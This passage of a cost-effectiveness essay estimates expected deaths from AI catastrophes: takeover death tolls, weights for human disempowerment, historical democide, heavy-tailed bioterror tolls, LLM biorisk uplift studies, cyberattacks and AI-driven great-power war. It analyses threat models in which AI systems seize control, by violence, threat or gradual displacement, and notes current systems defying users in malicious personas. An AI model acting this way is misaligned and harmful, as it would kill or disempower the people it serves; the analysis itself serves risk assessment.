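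Levin's 8% nevertheless has some support. One person who discussed Greenblatt's estimate found a death rate of around 35% implausible, and thought that less than 5% or more than 95% was more likely, even in a violent takeover. But Greenblatt's 35% is an average over all takeovers that stop short of extinction. It could be right even if a death rate near 35% is unlikely in any one takeover, because many cases in which few people die and some in which nearly everyone does could produce the same average.

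Levin also questions whether an AI system would weigh what it loses by sparing people at all. When current systems defy their users, he says, they have usually slipped into a delusional or malicious persona, and a future system in such a state might kill everyone even if this greatly harmed its own interests. This affects Greenblatt's 20% chance that a small motive to spare people would not be enough. Doubling that to 40% lowers the chance that people survive industrial expansion from 68% to 51%.

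### Why the average matters more than the shape

Clustering of outcomes at the extremes does not change expected deaths if the average toll stays the same. Suppose one kind of takeover always kills half of humanity, while another has an even chance of killing everyone or nobody. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is four billion in both cases. If the two takeovers are equally likely, making either one 1% less likely prevents the same number of expected deaths. Levin's case against partial die-offs therefore affects the estimated cost per life saved only if it also changes the average death toll.

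A donor assessing a programme that helps in only some outcomes needs a separate estimate of deaths for each kind of outcome. Better defences against pandemics, for example, might save millions of people from a weak AI system that releases a virus and then fails to take over, but might do nothing against a system with full control of the planet. Greenblatt notes that some work could reduce deaths from failed attempts even if it did not prevent a takeover in the long run.

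Ines also needs separate death tolls, and she could easily misuse Greenblatt's 35% by applying it only to her row for a partial die-off. That row contains only takeovers that kill at least 1% of people, while the 35% covers every takeover with survivors, including those that kill almost nobody. She gave a 3% probability to a partial die-off and 4.5% to disempowerment without killing. Applying the 35% to both rows together gives 210 million expected deaths among eight billion people, whereas applying it to the partial die-off row alone gives only 84 million.

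To match Greenblatt's total while keeping her own probabilities, Ines would have to assume that a partial die-off kills about 88% of people. The reconstruction of Levin's figure uses 50% for nearly the same range of outcomes. Ines uses 50% as her main estimate, which gives 120 million expected deaths, and 88% as a high alternative. Adding the 200 million expected deaths from extinction brings her total to 320 million, or 410 million with the higher share. The average share killed across all the outcomes in her 10% probability is then 40%, or 51% with the high alternative.

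### Whether the difference should change what anyone does

Greenblatt thinks these disputes matter little in practice because, on typical views, whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people shouldn't change anyone's actions much. Christiano similarly said of his own priorities that he considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he also cares a great deal about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation. This is reasonable for a longtermist, who can leave the death toll vague.

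A participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The participant argued that telling people everyone will almost certainly die, if that is false, could frighten them into supporting a cause they would otherwise rank lower, and compared this to climate activists claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares doubted that people care mainly about themselves and their families, and guessed that most would change their minds on reflection.

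When only present lives count, preventing a takeover that would kill 90% of people is 3.6 times as valuable as preventing one that would kill 25%. If all of Lifland's 10% were takeover risk and his other inputs stayed the same, saving a life would cost about $417 at the higher toll and $1,500 at the lower one. Both figures are well below the $4,500 for bed nets, so a donor choosing between AI work and bed nets could follow Greenblatt's advice and ignore the difference. The difference would matter to a donor who was also considering the prevention of engineered pandemics, which Lifland estimates would save a life for $1,000. AI work would be cheaper than that at a toll of 90% and more expensive at 25%.

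## Counting disempowerment that kills nobody

Ines assigned 4.5 percentage points of her 10% to disempowerment that kills nobody, which has added nothing to her 320 million expected deaths. A donor who counts only present lives still has to enter a number for this outcome, and can arrive at one in three ways.

The simplest method is to enter zero deaths and describe the loss separately. Every life in the total is then a death prevented, as in the figure for bed nets. But someone who sees only the total would think permanent tyranny does no harm.

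A donor could instead count the deaths that disempowerment causes indirectly, through neglect, lost income or repression. Because these are actual deaths, the donor can add them to the total without judging how bad it is to live without power. But the donor would have to estimate the death rate, since nobody has measured one for a world run by AI.

Or the donor could treat the loss of control as a partial loss of life. Health economists compare illnesses using disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If disempowerment had a similar weight, w, of 0.1, ten disempowered people would count as one death. Only this method counts harm to people who survive, but w is a value judgement, and small changes in it greatly change the total.

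### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

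If AI systems do most people's jobs better and more cheaply, those people lose their wages. Governments can then fund themselves by taxing AI profits, much as some states rely on oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens. Replacing lost wages with state payments can further weaken people's political influence, because the state gains power over those who depend on the payments just as it stops needing their taxes.

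Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, and their quality of life need not fall below today's. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because producers stop supplying what humans need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, in which AI displaces workers who then cannot afford to survive. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction.

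If a case kills at least 1% of people, Ines would enter it in one of her other rows. The row for disempowerment without killing therefore covers only cases in which fewer than 80 million of 8 billion people die. Multiplying by her 4.5% gives fewer than 3.6 million expected deaths, so indirect deaths can add very little to that row. She needs to set a period for counting deaths, and the lifetimes of the people alive when control is lost would be a sensible choice.

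Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential. Most of that potential belongs to future generations, so a donor who counts only present lives must exclude it from w. The weight should cover only what people lose by living through the change.

Critics doubt that the gradual scenario is likely. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that wages would disappear, but argues that humans would still own the capital and could tax whatever AI systems earned. It expects power to concentrate in a few hands, since a small fraction of people would own most of this capital. Its guess is that if developers align AI with human intentions, a few people are ten times as likely to hold nearly all power as all humans are to lose it.

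This objection bears more on who would have power over most people than on whether anyone would. Someone with no wages, little property and a vote the government can ignore is powerless whether AI systems or a few rich people rule. A donor who accepts the objection should therefore move probability from gradual disempowerment to dictatorship or oligarchy, rather than remove it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. He argues that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only reinforces the loss of influence, whereas real societies reflect on what is happening and organise against it. This makes a gradual, peaceful loss of power less likely. But Jedlička also thinks the spread of AI could bring major social conflict, which might kill people. Shifting probability from peaceful disempowerment to conflict could therefore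 raise expected deaths.

### A bloodless takeover

AI systems might also take control suddenly without killing anyone, perhaps by threatening violence that they never have to use. They could then prevent people from building rival AI systems or settling space, but otherwise leave people alone or even make them better off. A longtermist may regard this as a catastrophe, because humanity would never expand beyond Earth. Few people alive today expect to settle another planet, so a presentist would count much less harm.

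Present people would lose their say in how the world is run, but most of them have little say now. One respondent to the February 2026 survey of summit attendees asked how much control most of us have over what we spend our time doing even today. This suggests a low value for w. The main argument for a higher value is that people without power depend permanently on the goodwill of whoever has it.

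### What dictatorships have done

In a third scenario, a person or small group uses AI to rule permanently. Ines would put this in a sixth class for other outcomes. Many governments have held nearly unchecked power over their people, so history gives some guidance on how many deaths to expect.

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel compiled estimates of democide, his term for the intentional killing of unarmed people by governments. He included deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines but left out soldiers killed in battle. In *Death By Government*, he put the total for 1900–87 at almost 170 million and thought it could conceivably be near 360 million. The most lethal regime was the Khmer Rouge, which by his estimate killed over 31% of Cambodia's people in less than four years.

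Rummel later raised his total for the whole century from 174 million to 262 million (*20th Century Democide*). The Chinese famine around 1960 accounts for 38 million of the increase and colonial rule for the other 50 million. He had estimated that the famine killed 27 million people, but had not counted them because he did not consider it intentional. Marginal Revolution (2005) quotes his explanation for changing his mind and accepting a toll of 38 million from the writers Jung Chang and Jon Halliday.

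A count of indirect deaths includes people who starved because their rulers neglected them, so the total is the same whether or not Mao's government intended the famine. The quality of the sources matters much more than intent. The political scientist Barbara Harff found that Rummel almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She lowered her own estimate for Cambodia to 1.2–1.3 million after reading a demographic study by the CIA. That is about 18% of a population of 7 million, a little over half the share Rummel estimated.

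*Tito's Slaughterhouse* (Dulić 2004) compared Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia with demographic research and found them much too high. Many came from hearsay and from highly biased authors. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out, but Dulić thought this especially doubtful where the high and low estimates are far apart. After Rummel responded, *A Reply to Rummel* (Dulić 2004) complained that Rummel had avoided this central point about sources. Other estimates of the twentieth century's victims of genocide and mass killing go as low as 60 million.

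These totals imply rough annual rates. The world's population averaged about 2.7 billion between 1900 and 1987, so 170 million deaths over those 88 years means governments killed about 0.07% of humanity each year. The table applies such rates to 8.2 billion people over 30 years, except in the last row. That row applies the total share of Cambodia's population that the Khmer Rouge killed, and applies it only once.

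| Historical basis | Deaths | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million killed, 1900–99 | 50 million | 0.6% |
| 170 million killed, 1900–87 | 175 million | 2% |
| 262 million killed, 1900–99 | 210 million | 2.5% |
| 360 million killed, 1900–87 | 370 million | 4.5% |
| Khmer Rouge, by Rummel's estimate | 2.5 billion | 31% |

The averages include people who lived in democracies, which by Rummel's count committed only about 1% of the killing, so the rate under dictators was higher than average. They also include foreigners killed in wars, but a single world government would have no foreign enemies.

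A dictatorship can also be harsh without killing many people. Harff points out that Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. She considers unchecked power a condition that permits mass killing rather than its root cause. The highest tolls came from regimes trying to remake society according to an ideology. Other research she cites found that mass killings often follow an abrupt change of power or a serious armed challenge to the government.

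A ruler with advanced AI might kill many people while taking control and few afterwards, because surveillance could stop a rebellion before it began. But Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that the threat of an uprising or a coup has limited the worst abuses. Automated forces would remove both limits. A permanent regime would also have more time than any past dictatorship to fall under the control of someone like Pol Pot.

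A death toll of about 2% of the world's population is a reasonable middle estimate, though the actual toll could easily be close to zero or many times higher. If Ines gave permanent world dictatorship a 1% chance, repression would add about 1.6 million expected deaths to her 320 million.

### What a weight of 0.1 does to the total

The third method gives much larger numbers. If 8.2 billion people lose control of their future and w is 0.1, the loss equals 820 million deaths. That is nearly five times Rummel's original estimate of how many people governments killed between 1900 and 1987. Each increase of 0.01 in w adds 82 million deaths.

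A presentist should reduce these figures by the cohort share, as with deaths. If people did not lose control until 2055, 72% of today's population would still be alive, and the 820 million would fall to about 590 million.

Whether disempowerment then makes up most of the total depends on its probability. The person who ran the December 2025 poll on what counts as doom put its probability at 60%, and that of catastrophes with mass deaths at 15%. With w at 0.1, his 60% comes to 492 million death-equivalents. His 15% would produce more expected deaths than that only if those catastrophes killed more than 40% of humanity on average.

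Ines gives only a 4.5% probability to disempowerment that kills nobody, which is an expected 360 million of her 8 billion people. She should also count the survivors of a partial die-off, because they lose control too. On her main estimate, half of humanity survives such a die-off, which adds an expected 120 million. She therefore expects 480 million people to be left alive without control, and at a w of 0.1 they count as 48 million death-equivalents. If w is above 0.42, the loss to these survivors outweighs her 200 million expected deaths from extinction. Above 0.67, it outweighs all 320 million expected deaths.

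Donors can test a proposed weight w by asking what people would give up to avoid disempowerment. A w of 0.1 implies that someone with 40 years left to live would be willing to give up four of them. If that seems absurdly high for avoiding a comfortable life under AI rule, w should be lower. But people might also give up those years because they fear that their rulers would later kill them. Donors who have already counted indirect deaths should leave that fear out of w, or they will count the same danger twice.

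### Outcomes worse than death

Limiting w to values between 0 and 1 assumes that disempowerment is never worse than death. Nick Bostrom has compared futures in which life goes on as usual, AI gives everyone longevity, or AI kills everyone. One reader objected that this leaves out futures in which many people live in inescapable servitude. The reader thought that nearly succeeding at alignment would typically lead to such a future, for example if powerful people made AI obey only them and used it to rule everyone else forever.

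Others replied that servitude would lose its economic purpose once machines did every job better than people. Rulers who were selfish but not cruel might let everyone else live well, since this would take almost none of their wealth. The reader answered that powerful people also want to feel dominant, and that this desire has led to cruelty many times in history. Cheap labour was only one reason for past cruelty, so removing that motive weakens the case for treating servitude as the usual result but does not rule out a w above 1.

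One participant in this exchange imagined a ruler who gave everyone eternal life in luxury but brainwashed them into gratitude, and thought this might still be vastly better than the world today. Greenblatt would count many of these people as dead, because his death count includes drastic changes made to people's minds without their consent. A donor who follows him has already counted those people as deaths, so must leave them out of w.

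If w is 2, each year of servitude is as bad as an ordinary year is good. A 1% chance of such servitude for 8.2 billion people comes to 164 million death-equivalents. The weight could be far higher if the rulers also prolonged people's lives. Someone with 36 good years left who instead suffered for 1,000 years, each as bad as a good year is good, would lose about 29 times as much as if they had died.

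### Outcomes where people are better off

The weight could also be negative. The poll's author expects that AI would probably help even disempowered humans end poverty and ageing quickly. Suppose people alive in 2045 would have had an average of 36 years left, and AI rulers gave them another 20. If each year under AI rule were worth 0.9 of an ordinary year, those 56 years would be worth 50.4 ordinary years. The takeover would leave people better off by 14.4 years, or 40% of what they would lose by dying, so w would be −0.4.

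This result depends on what would have happened without the takeover. If AI under human control would also have given people the extra 20 years, the takeover doesn't lengthen their lives, and only the loss of a tenth of each year remains. For w to be negative, people must be better off under AI rule than they would have been if the programme had prevented it, not just better off than people are today.

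In a comment on a forum post of the paper by Kulveit, Matthew Barnett suggested that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. The comparison shows that losing relative power need not be a disaster. But judging the aristocracy's decline to be good means counting the gains to everyone else. If the gains from human disempowerment went mainly to AI systems, a donor counting only present human lives could not use them to lower w.

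### Reporting deaths and death-equivalents separately

Adding death-equivalents to deaths and calling the sum "lives saved" can make a programme that prevents no deaths appear to prevent them. If all of Lifland's 10% were disempowerment without killing, and his other inputs stayed the same, spending $3 billion with w at 0.1 would "save" 800,000 lives at $3,750 each. That looks cheaper than bed nets at $4,500, though nobody would have died without the programme. With w at 0.05, the cost would be $7,500 per life, and bed nets would look better. Both comparisons are unfair because the bed-net figure counts only deaths and leaves out the illness that nets prevent.

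A negative weight is just as misleading. Counting Ines's 480 million survivors at −0.4 would subtract 192 million from her 320 million expected deaths, even though longer lives for some people do not bring others back. Two donors who agreed on every probability and death toll could also publish very different numbers of lives saved because they valued freedom differently, and a reader would not know that this was their only disagreement.

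Ines can avoid these problems by counting only deaths, including indirect ones, in her cost per life saved. She can then report the number of people left alive without control separately and show what several weights would imply.

| Entry | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Deaths from extinction and partial die-off | 320 million |
| Indirect deaths in disempowerment without killing | Less than 3.6 million |
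| People left alive without control | 480 million |
| Death-equivalents if w = −0.4 | −192 million |
| Death-equivalents if w = 0.1 | 48 million |
| Death-equivalents if w = 0.5 | 240 million |
| Death-equivalents if w = 2 | 960 million |

An estimate for a programme that prevents only disempowerment without killing can also include the weight, w, at which the programme matches bed nets. On Lifland's inputs, that weight is about 0.083. A donor would then choose the programme over the nets only if they would give up more than a twelfth of their remaining years to avoid disempowerment.

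## Estimating deaths from mass-casualty attacks made with AI

Ines gave a mass-casualty attack a 5% chance by 2100, the highest probability in her table, but she has not yet given it a death toll. The row covers attacks that kill anywhere from a few thousand people to billions, except those that form part of an AI takeover. To convert her 5% into expected deaths, she needs the mean toll, which is the average across all possible attacks, weighted by their probability. The mean can be many times the toll of a typical attack, because a few very unlikely but very deadly attacks can account for most of it.

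### Heavy-tailed death tolls

Death tolls vary far more than adult heights, which cluster around an average, with no adult ten times as tall as another. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if events much larger than the average are rare but still common enough to matter. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical example. If Americans' heights followed a heavy-tailed distribution with roughly the present average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

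In the 9,101 deadly terrorist attacks since 1968 that Clauset and colleagues examined, the average toll was 4.35 deaths, but the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people. The larger tolls fitted a power law, which means that each time the minimum toll is multiplied by ten, the number of attacks that reach it falls by the same factor. The Pareto exponent, α, determines that factor. It is ten if α is 1 but only about three if α is 0.5, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

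Researchers often report a different exponent, α + 1, which describes how often each exact death toll occurs. The 2.38 that Clauset and colleagues found for terrorism therefore corresponds to a Pareto exponent (α) of about 1.4.

### Attacks that kill at least 100,000 people

Suppose we know only that an attack will kill at least 100,000 people and that tolls follow a Pareto distribution:

chance of killing at least x people = (100,000 ÷ x)^α

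No attack can kill more people than are alive, so we rule out tolls above 8.2 billion and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 100%. If α is 1, the mean is then 100,000 times the natural logarithm of 82,000, or about 1.1 million. If α is 0.5, the mean is the square root of 100,000 × 8.2 billion, or about 29 million.

| Pareto exponent | Median toll | Mean toll | Chance of more than 100 million deaths | Share of expected deaths from attacks that large |
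|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 160,000 | 350,000 | 0.006% | 5% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 1.1 million | 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 320,000 | 14 million | 1.5% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 400,000 | 29 million | 2.8% | 89% |

Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.5 doubles the median number of deaths per attack but multiplies the mean by about 25. With an exponent of 0.5, about 94% of attacks kill fewer people than the mean, and nearly 90% of expected deaths come from the 2.8% of attacks that kill more than 100 million.

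Even a record of twenty past attacks would give a poor estimate of that mean. If the true exponent were 0.5, there would be a 56% chance that none of the twenty had killed more than 100 million people. The average of the recorded tolls would then leave out the larger attacks, which account for most of the expected deaths.

We could assign the probability of tolls above 8.2 billion to attacks that kill everyone, instead of ruling those tolls out. That barely changes the mean if α is 1, but doubles it to 57 million if α is 0.5. Ines should rule those tolls out, because her extinction row already includes attacks that kill everyone.

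### What the historical record can settle

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) analysed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. They estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack as large as that of 11 September over those forty years, so an attack of that size was not a statistical outlier. However, they could not tell whether a power law described the death tolls better than two alternatives whose tails eventually thin out faster. One alternative was the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the tolls follow a bell curve, and which the 2007 paper had rejected.

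The choice of curve matters even for attacks of a size that has already happened. *Discussion of “Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events”* (2013) notes that Clauset and Woodard's forecasts of another attack of that size in 2012–2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the model and on how often terrorists struck. An attack that killed 100,000 people would be more than thirty times as deadly as any attack in their data.

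Epidemics may be a better guide to the worst attacks, because a contagious disease can keep killing long after its release. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Their tail estimate corresponds to a Pareto exponent of about 0.6, with a range of about 0.5 to 0.9 within one standard error. The mean toll of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people would be about 36 million at the low end of that range and 1.8 million at the high end.

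Cirillo and Taleb also argue that a simple average of past epidemics is too low, because the record contains none of the largest events that the tail allows. Correcting for this raises their mean from 4.9 million to 7 million deaths. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on “Tail risk of contagious diseases”*, reanalysed the same epidemics and found that distributions without fat tails could explain them equally well. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) reports that other curves, such as a version of the log-normal, fit better than a power law.

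Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, faced the same difficulty in estimating the average toll of a deliberate epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Most of his estimates, which came from studies of past epidemics and a survey, fell between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Experts in his survey thought human-caused epidemics that deadly were much less likely than the historical data imply. If they are right, the curve for natural epidemics overstates how likely the deadliest attacks are.

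Records of biological attacks themselves are even thinner. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used them, together with the history of biological warfare, to estimate how often attacks of different sizes would occur. In a century they expected:

- 100 attacks that each kill 1–10 people
- 10 that each kill 100–1,000
- 1 that kills 10,000–100,000

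Each step up in size is a tenth as likely as the step before but a hundred times as deadly, so it adds ten times as many expected deaths.

For still larger attacks, Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended a power law with an exponent of 0.5, taken from earlier work on biological and chemical terrorism. Assuming one attack a year, the curve gives a 0.3% yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people and a 0.0014% chance of one that kills more than 5 billion. But it also assumes that every attack kills someone, and only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite from 1972–2014 killed anyone. With so few deadly attacks, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

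### The part of the risk that AI adds

A programme that makes AI safer cannot prevent an attack that would have happened without AI, so a donor should count only the increase in risk that AI causes. Most published figures for engineered pandemics cover the whole risk. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* cites several, including a 7.6% chance, derived from Metaculus forecasts, that before 2100 an engineered pathogen will cut the world's population by at least a tenth within a five-year period. Some of that risk comes from state weapons programmes and laboratory accidents that have nothing to do with AI.

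Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, tried to estimate how much large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, add to the risk of human-caused epidemics. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that chance would change if LLMs reached certain levels of ability or if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

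The summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| LLMs match a top team of virologists on a test of practical problems | 1.5% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory checks on orders of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

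On the virology test, AI adds 1.2 percentage points, which is four-fifths of the resulting 1.5%. In the influenza scenario, it adds 0.95 points, and the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of that increase. These differences between medians are approximate.

Most participants expected LLMs to match the virologists only after 2030. Tests by the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their forecasts would then put the risk at 1.5%. But the experts may have assumed that an AI with a high score could also help people in a laboratory, which the score alone does not show.

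An extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk adds about 13,000 expected deaths a year if the mean toll is 1.1 million, and about 350,000 if it is 29 million. The choice of exponent therefore affects the estimate far more than the choice between the virology and influenza scenarios.

Righetti's estimate for attacks by individuals or very small groups is close to the lower figure. He estimated that if AI became good enough at helping these attackers and nobody added new protections, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave a smaller increase in deaths, from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. His agreement with Williams and colleagues is weak confirmation, since he helped write their study and used forecasts from it.

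His 2,000 and 14,000 are also midpoints of very wide ranges. The range for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, with a 5% chance that the true value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. A donor who wants the expected number of deaths needs the average over the whole range, which the high values pull well above the midpoint. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, the average is about four times the midpoint, which raises AI's added toll from 12,000 deaths a year to around 50,000.

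### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help beginners with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without LLMs. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters turned off.

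Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with LLMs found the models less helpful as the trial went on.

Only nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The trial is good evidence against a large boost from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

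Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median respondent expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed, about five times the actual share. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which Ines should leave out of a row for attacks. They also include outbreaks that do $1 trillion in damage but kill fewer than 100,000 people.

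This survey suggests that the earlier 1.5% was too high for the models then available. LLMs had already matched the virologists, yet the respondents gave a median of 0.3% before they knew how the novices had done. Although a different group had given the 1.5%, the lower figure is easier to explain if a high score on a virology test translates only partly into practical help.

Newer models could produce a different result. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Righetti notes that OpenAI warned in 2025 that models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The respondents expected 7% of participants with LLMs to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median respondent would put the yearly risk at 0.7%. Parry and colleagues also found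 that the respondents disagreed widely at the start, when the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

### What Ines should enter

Ines chooses an exponent of 0.5 because Millett and Snyder-Beattie used it for biological and chemical terrorism and it is close to Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for epidemics. Her 5% probability must cover attacks of the same minimum size as her mean death toll. If it covers all attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, the mean is 2.9 million and the row adds about 140,000 expected deaths. If it covers only attacks with at least 100,000 deaths, the mean is 29 million and the row adds 1.4 million. Applying the 29 million mean to a 5% probability of an attack with at least 1,000 deaths would overstate the expected deaths tenfold.

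She restricts her 5% to attacks that kill at least 100,000 people, since smaller ones account for less than 1% of the expected deaths on this curve. The experts' forecasts give some support for the 5%. With safeguards, AI added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, which would amount to about 7% by 2100 if it stayed constant. Without safeguards, an extra 1.2 points a year until 2100 would mean an expected 0.9 epidemics and about 25 million deaths. But a forecast for 2028 is a weak basis for assuming that either figure would last for 74 years.

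| Basis for the estimate | Expected deaths by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 5% chance, at least 1,000 deaths | 140,000 |
| 5% chance, at least 100,000 deaths | 1.4 million |
| Experts' forecasts with safeguards, extended to 2100 | 2 million |
| Experts' forecasts without new safeguards, extended to 2100 | 25 million |

Ines expects attacks to cause 1.4 million deaths, less than half a per cent of the 320 million she expects from extinction and partial die-offs, even though an attack is the most likely catastrophe in her table. An attack would have to kill 640 million people on average to add a tenth to the 320 million.

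Some people do expect tolls on that scale. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2008 conference survey in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic killing at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2% chance of one causing extinction. The difference is a roughly 8% chance of a pandemic that kills at least a billion people but leaves survivors, or at least 80 million expected deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the survey's answers highly subjective and probably unreliable, and the figure includes attacks and accidents that don't involve AI. But if AI caused a quarter of that risk, it would add at least 20 million expected deaths, fourteen times Ines's figure of 1.4 million. She can use her figure as the main estimate but should recalculate with 20 million.

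### Deaths from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks can kill people by shutting down services they depend on, such as hospitals or electricity. Deaths from these attacks need a separate estimate because they can't be predicted from the history of epidemics.

In September 2020, ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays, disabled systems at the university hospital in Düsseldorf. An ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, and she died. Prosecutors investigated the attack as a possible homicide but could not show that the delay had caused her death. The link was clearer in a London case. A 2024 ransomware attack on a hospital trust's laboratory supplier led to a long wait for a patient's blood test, and the trust acknowledged in 2025 that the wait had contributed to the patient's death.

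Counting only individual cases leaves out patients whose care suffered in less obvious ways. Researchers at the University of Minnesota compared death rates at American hospitals before and during ransomware attacks. They estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours and nobody has publicly linked a death to the blackout.

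The upper Minnesota estimate is about 11 deaths a year. If the worldwide toll were a hundred times as high, to allow for other patients, other countries and more capable attackers, and AI caused all of it, about 80,000 people would die by 2100, a small addition to Ines's 1.4 million. A winter blackout lasting weeks could kill many more, but if the chance of one were 1%, it would have to kill 140 million people to add another 1.4 million expected deaths.

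## Estimating deaths from a great-power war that grows out of AI competition

Ines estimated a 2% chance that competition over AI will cause a war between major powers by 2100. She counts wars that AI systems start in order to seize power in her takeover rows, so this row covers only wars that governments enter deliberately or by mistake. The death toll is very uncertain because a war between the United States and China could end after a few naval battles or could turn nuclear and cause worldwide famine.

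### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence first may decide to attack before that happens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the first state to build superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not it kept control of its AI. They expect states to respond with sabotage and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state might begin by spying on the project and secretly tampering with its training runs. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

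Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, and that the fear of sabotage would discourage states from racing for dominance. They cite two precedents for considering a preventive attack. Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the precedents show only that people take the idea seriously. But data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States.

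War harms both sides, so two rational governments should usually prefer a deal. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses the political scientist James Fearon's work to explain why they might not reach one. Each government hides what its AI can do, so the two may disagree about who would win. The country that got superintelligence could also later break its promises, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of becoming that dominant. One reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10%, mainly because rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

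A government that believes the danger is real might attack even if such dominance is impossible. But Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that uncertainty can also discourage an attack. China may doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States would get it, or that Americans would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The more China doubts these things, the less reassurance it needs to refrain from attacking.

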